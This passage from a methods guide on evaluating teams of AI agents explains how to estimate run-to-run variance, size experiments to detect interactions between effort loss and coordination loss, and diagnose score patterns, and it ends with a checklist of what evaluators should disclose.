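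The correlation can also be negative. If one agent does extra work whenever another falls behind, individual scores will vary a lot while the team's total hardly changes. Treating the agents as independent will then make the experiment look less precise than it is. Analysing one total per run avoids both errors. To find out which agent held back, an evaluator can still analyse the individual scores with a statistical model that groups them by run. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) does this with ratings from simulated social media users.

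Running the same project under all four conditions also helps, because comparing conditions within each project removes differences in difficulty between projects. The evaluator can also keep the subtask order and the timing of any scripts the same, but she can't make the agents repeat themselves exactly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents through the same 500 tasks ten times. Each agent's best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

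### How many runs does an interaction need?

To choose the number of projects, the evaluator needs to know how much scores vary from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation is six subtasks, or 27 percent of the team's average of 22. That is plausible because the healthy kitchen teams averaged 7.4 soups with a standard deviation of 2.1, or 28 percent. But scores on a different task may vary much more or less. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that detecting a 3.4-point gap between two methods of improving agents takes five runs per method on one benchmark and 23 on another. The evaluator should therefore run a pilot to measure the variation.

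The interaction combines four averages, so the uncertainty of all four adds up. If each condition has $n$ independent runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the interaction is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of size $I$ at the 5 percent significance level, she needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{4\sigma^2}{I^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{4 \times 36}{16} \approx 71$$

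runs per condition, or 284 in total.

Using the same projects in every condition reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose 20 of the 36 units of variance come from differences in project difficulty that are the same in every condition. Comparing conditions within each project removes those 20 units and leaves 16. The formula then gives 32 projects, and a small correction for estimating the variance raises that to 34, or 136 runs.

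A single difference takes far fewer runs to detect. Without matched projects, the effort loss of 8, from 40 to 32, needs only about nine runs per condition, an eighth as many as the interaction needs. A well-known rule of thumb gives an even higher ratio. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, which in this example would be the average effort loss or the average coordination loss. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many runs.

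With too few runs, an evaluator can easily misread an interaction. Suppose she has 15 unmatched runs per condition and gets the same averages. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effort loss without coordination runs from about 3.5 to 12.5, and the interval with coordination from −0.5 to 8.5. The first loss is statistically significant and the second isn't, so she might conclude that agents hold back only when they don't have to coordinate. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this inference among the reasons underpowered interaction studies seem to work. The interval for the interaction runs from about −2 to 10, so the data don't show that the two losses differ.

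With 34 matched projects, the results are much clearer:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 18 | 16.0 to 20.0 |
| Effort loss without coordination | 8 | 6.0 to 10.0 |
| Effort loss with coordination | 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Coordination loss with solo-like accountability | 14 | 12.0 to 16.0 |
| Coordination loss under team conditions | 10 | 8.0 to 12.0 |
| Interaction | 4 | 1.2 to 6.8 |

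These intervals assume that each loss is the same size on every project. It probably isn't, because some projects have more shared files. If the interaction varies between projects with a standard deviation of four, the variance for each project rises from 64 to 80. By the simple formula, the evaluator then needs about 40 projects instead of 32.

She could instead run every condition four times per project. She would then need only 16 projects, but the number of runs would rise from 160 to 256. New projects therefore give her more information per run than repeat runs on the same project. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of every pairing on a single coding task, which measures the variation on that task precisely but can't show whether the results hold on another.

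### From results to diagnoses

The table below lists some patterns the evaluator might find. Each set of four scores follows the order used in the table of positive controls: solo-like without coordination, team conditions without coordination, solo-like with coordination, and the real team.

| Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 40, 30, 40, 30 | Effort loss |
| 40, 40, 28, 28 | Coordination loss |
| 40, 32, 26, 22 | Both, with an interaction; report what each change would recover |
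| 28, 28, 28, 28, when the evaluator expected 40 | No process loss; the agents can't do the rest, or the estimate of potential was wrong |
| 48, 32, 31, 22, when agents with a plain solo prompt total 40 | The solo-like prompt raises effort above normal, so the first score overstates potential |
| The real team scores low, but the logs contain correct solutions that agents replaced with the group's | Conformity |
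| 40, 40, 40, 28 | Cannot tell from scores; agents may hold back only when they see real teammates, or accountability may prevent clashes |
| The intervals include both zero and a loss large enough to matter | Cannot tell; the experiment needs more runs |
| The method misses a planted fault that did lower the score | Cannot tell; the method isn't sensitive enough |

For the pattern 40, 40, 40, 28, an evaluator can often settle the question by checking the logs for how much code the agents in the real team wrote.

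### What the evaluator should disclose

Another researcher should be able to check the diagnosis and repeat the experiment, so the published results should include:

- the full prompt for each condition, with the differences marked, and the models, settings, tools and budgets
- how the evaluator calculated potential performance, and the agents' scores with a plain solo prompt
- the average and standard deviation for all four conditions, with the numbers of projects and runs
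- both routes from potential to actual performance, and the interaction, each with a confidence interval
- evidence that the accountability prompt changed how much work the agents did
- the results of the positive controls, including how often the method found a fault where nobody had planted one
- the smallest loss the experiment could reliably detect, calculated before the main runs
- how many runs she excluded, and why
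- how many runs nobody could diagnose
- every comparison she made, including those that showed nothing
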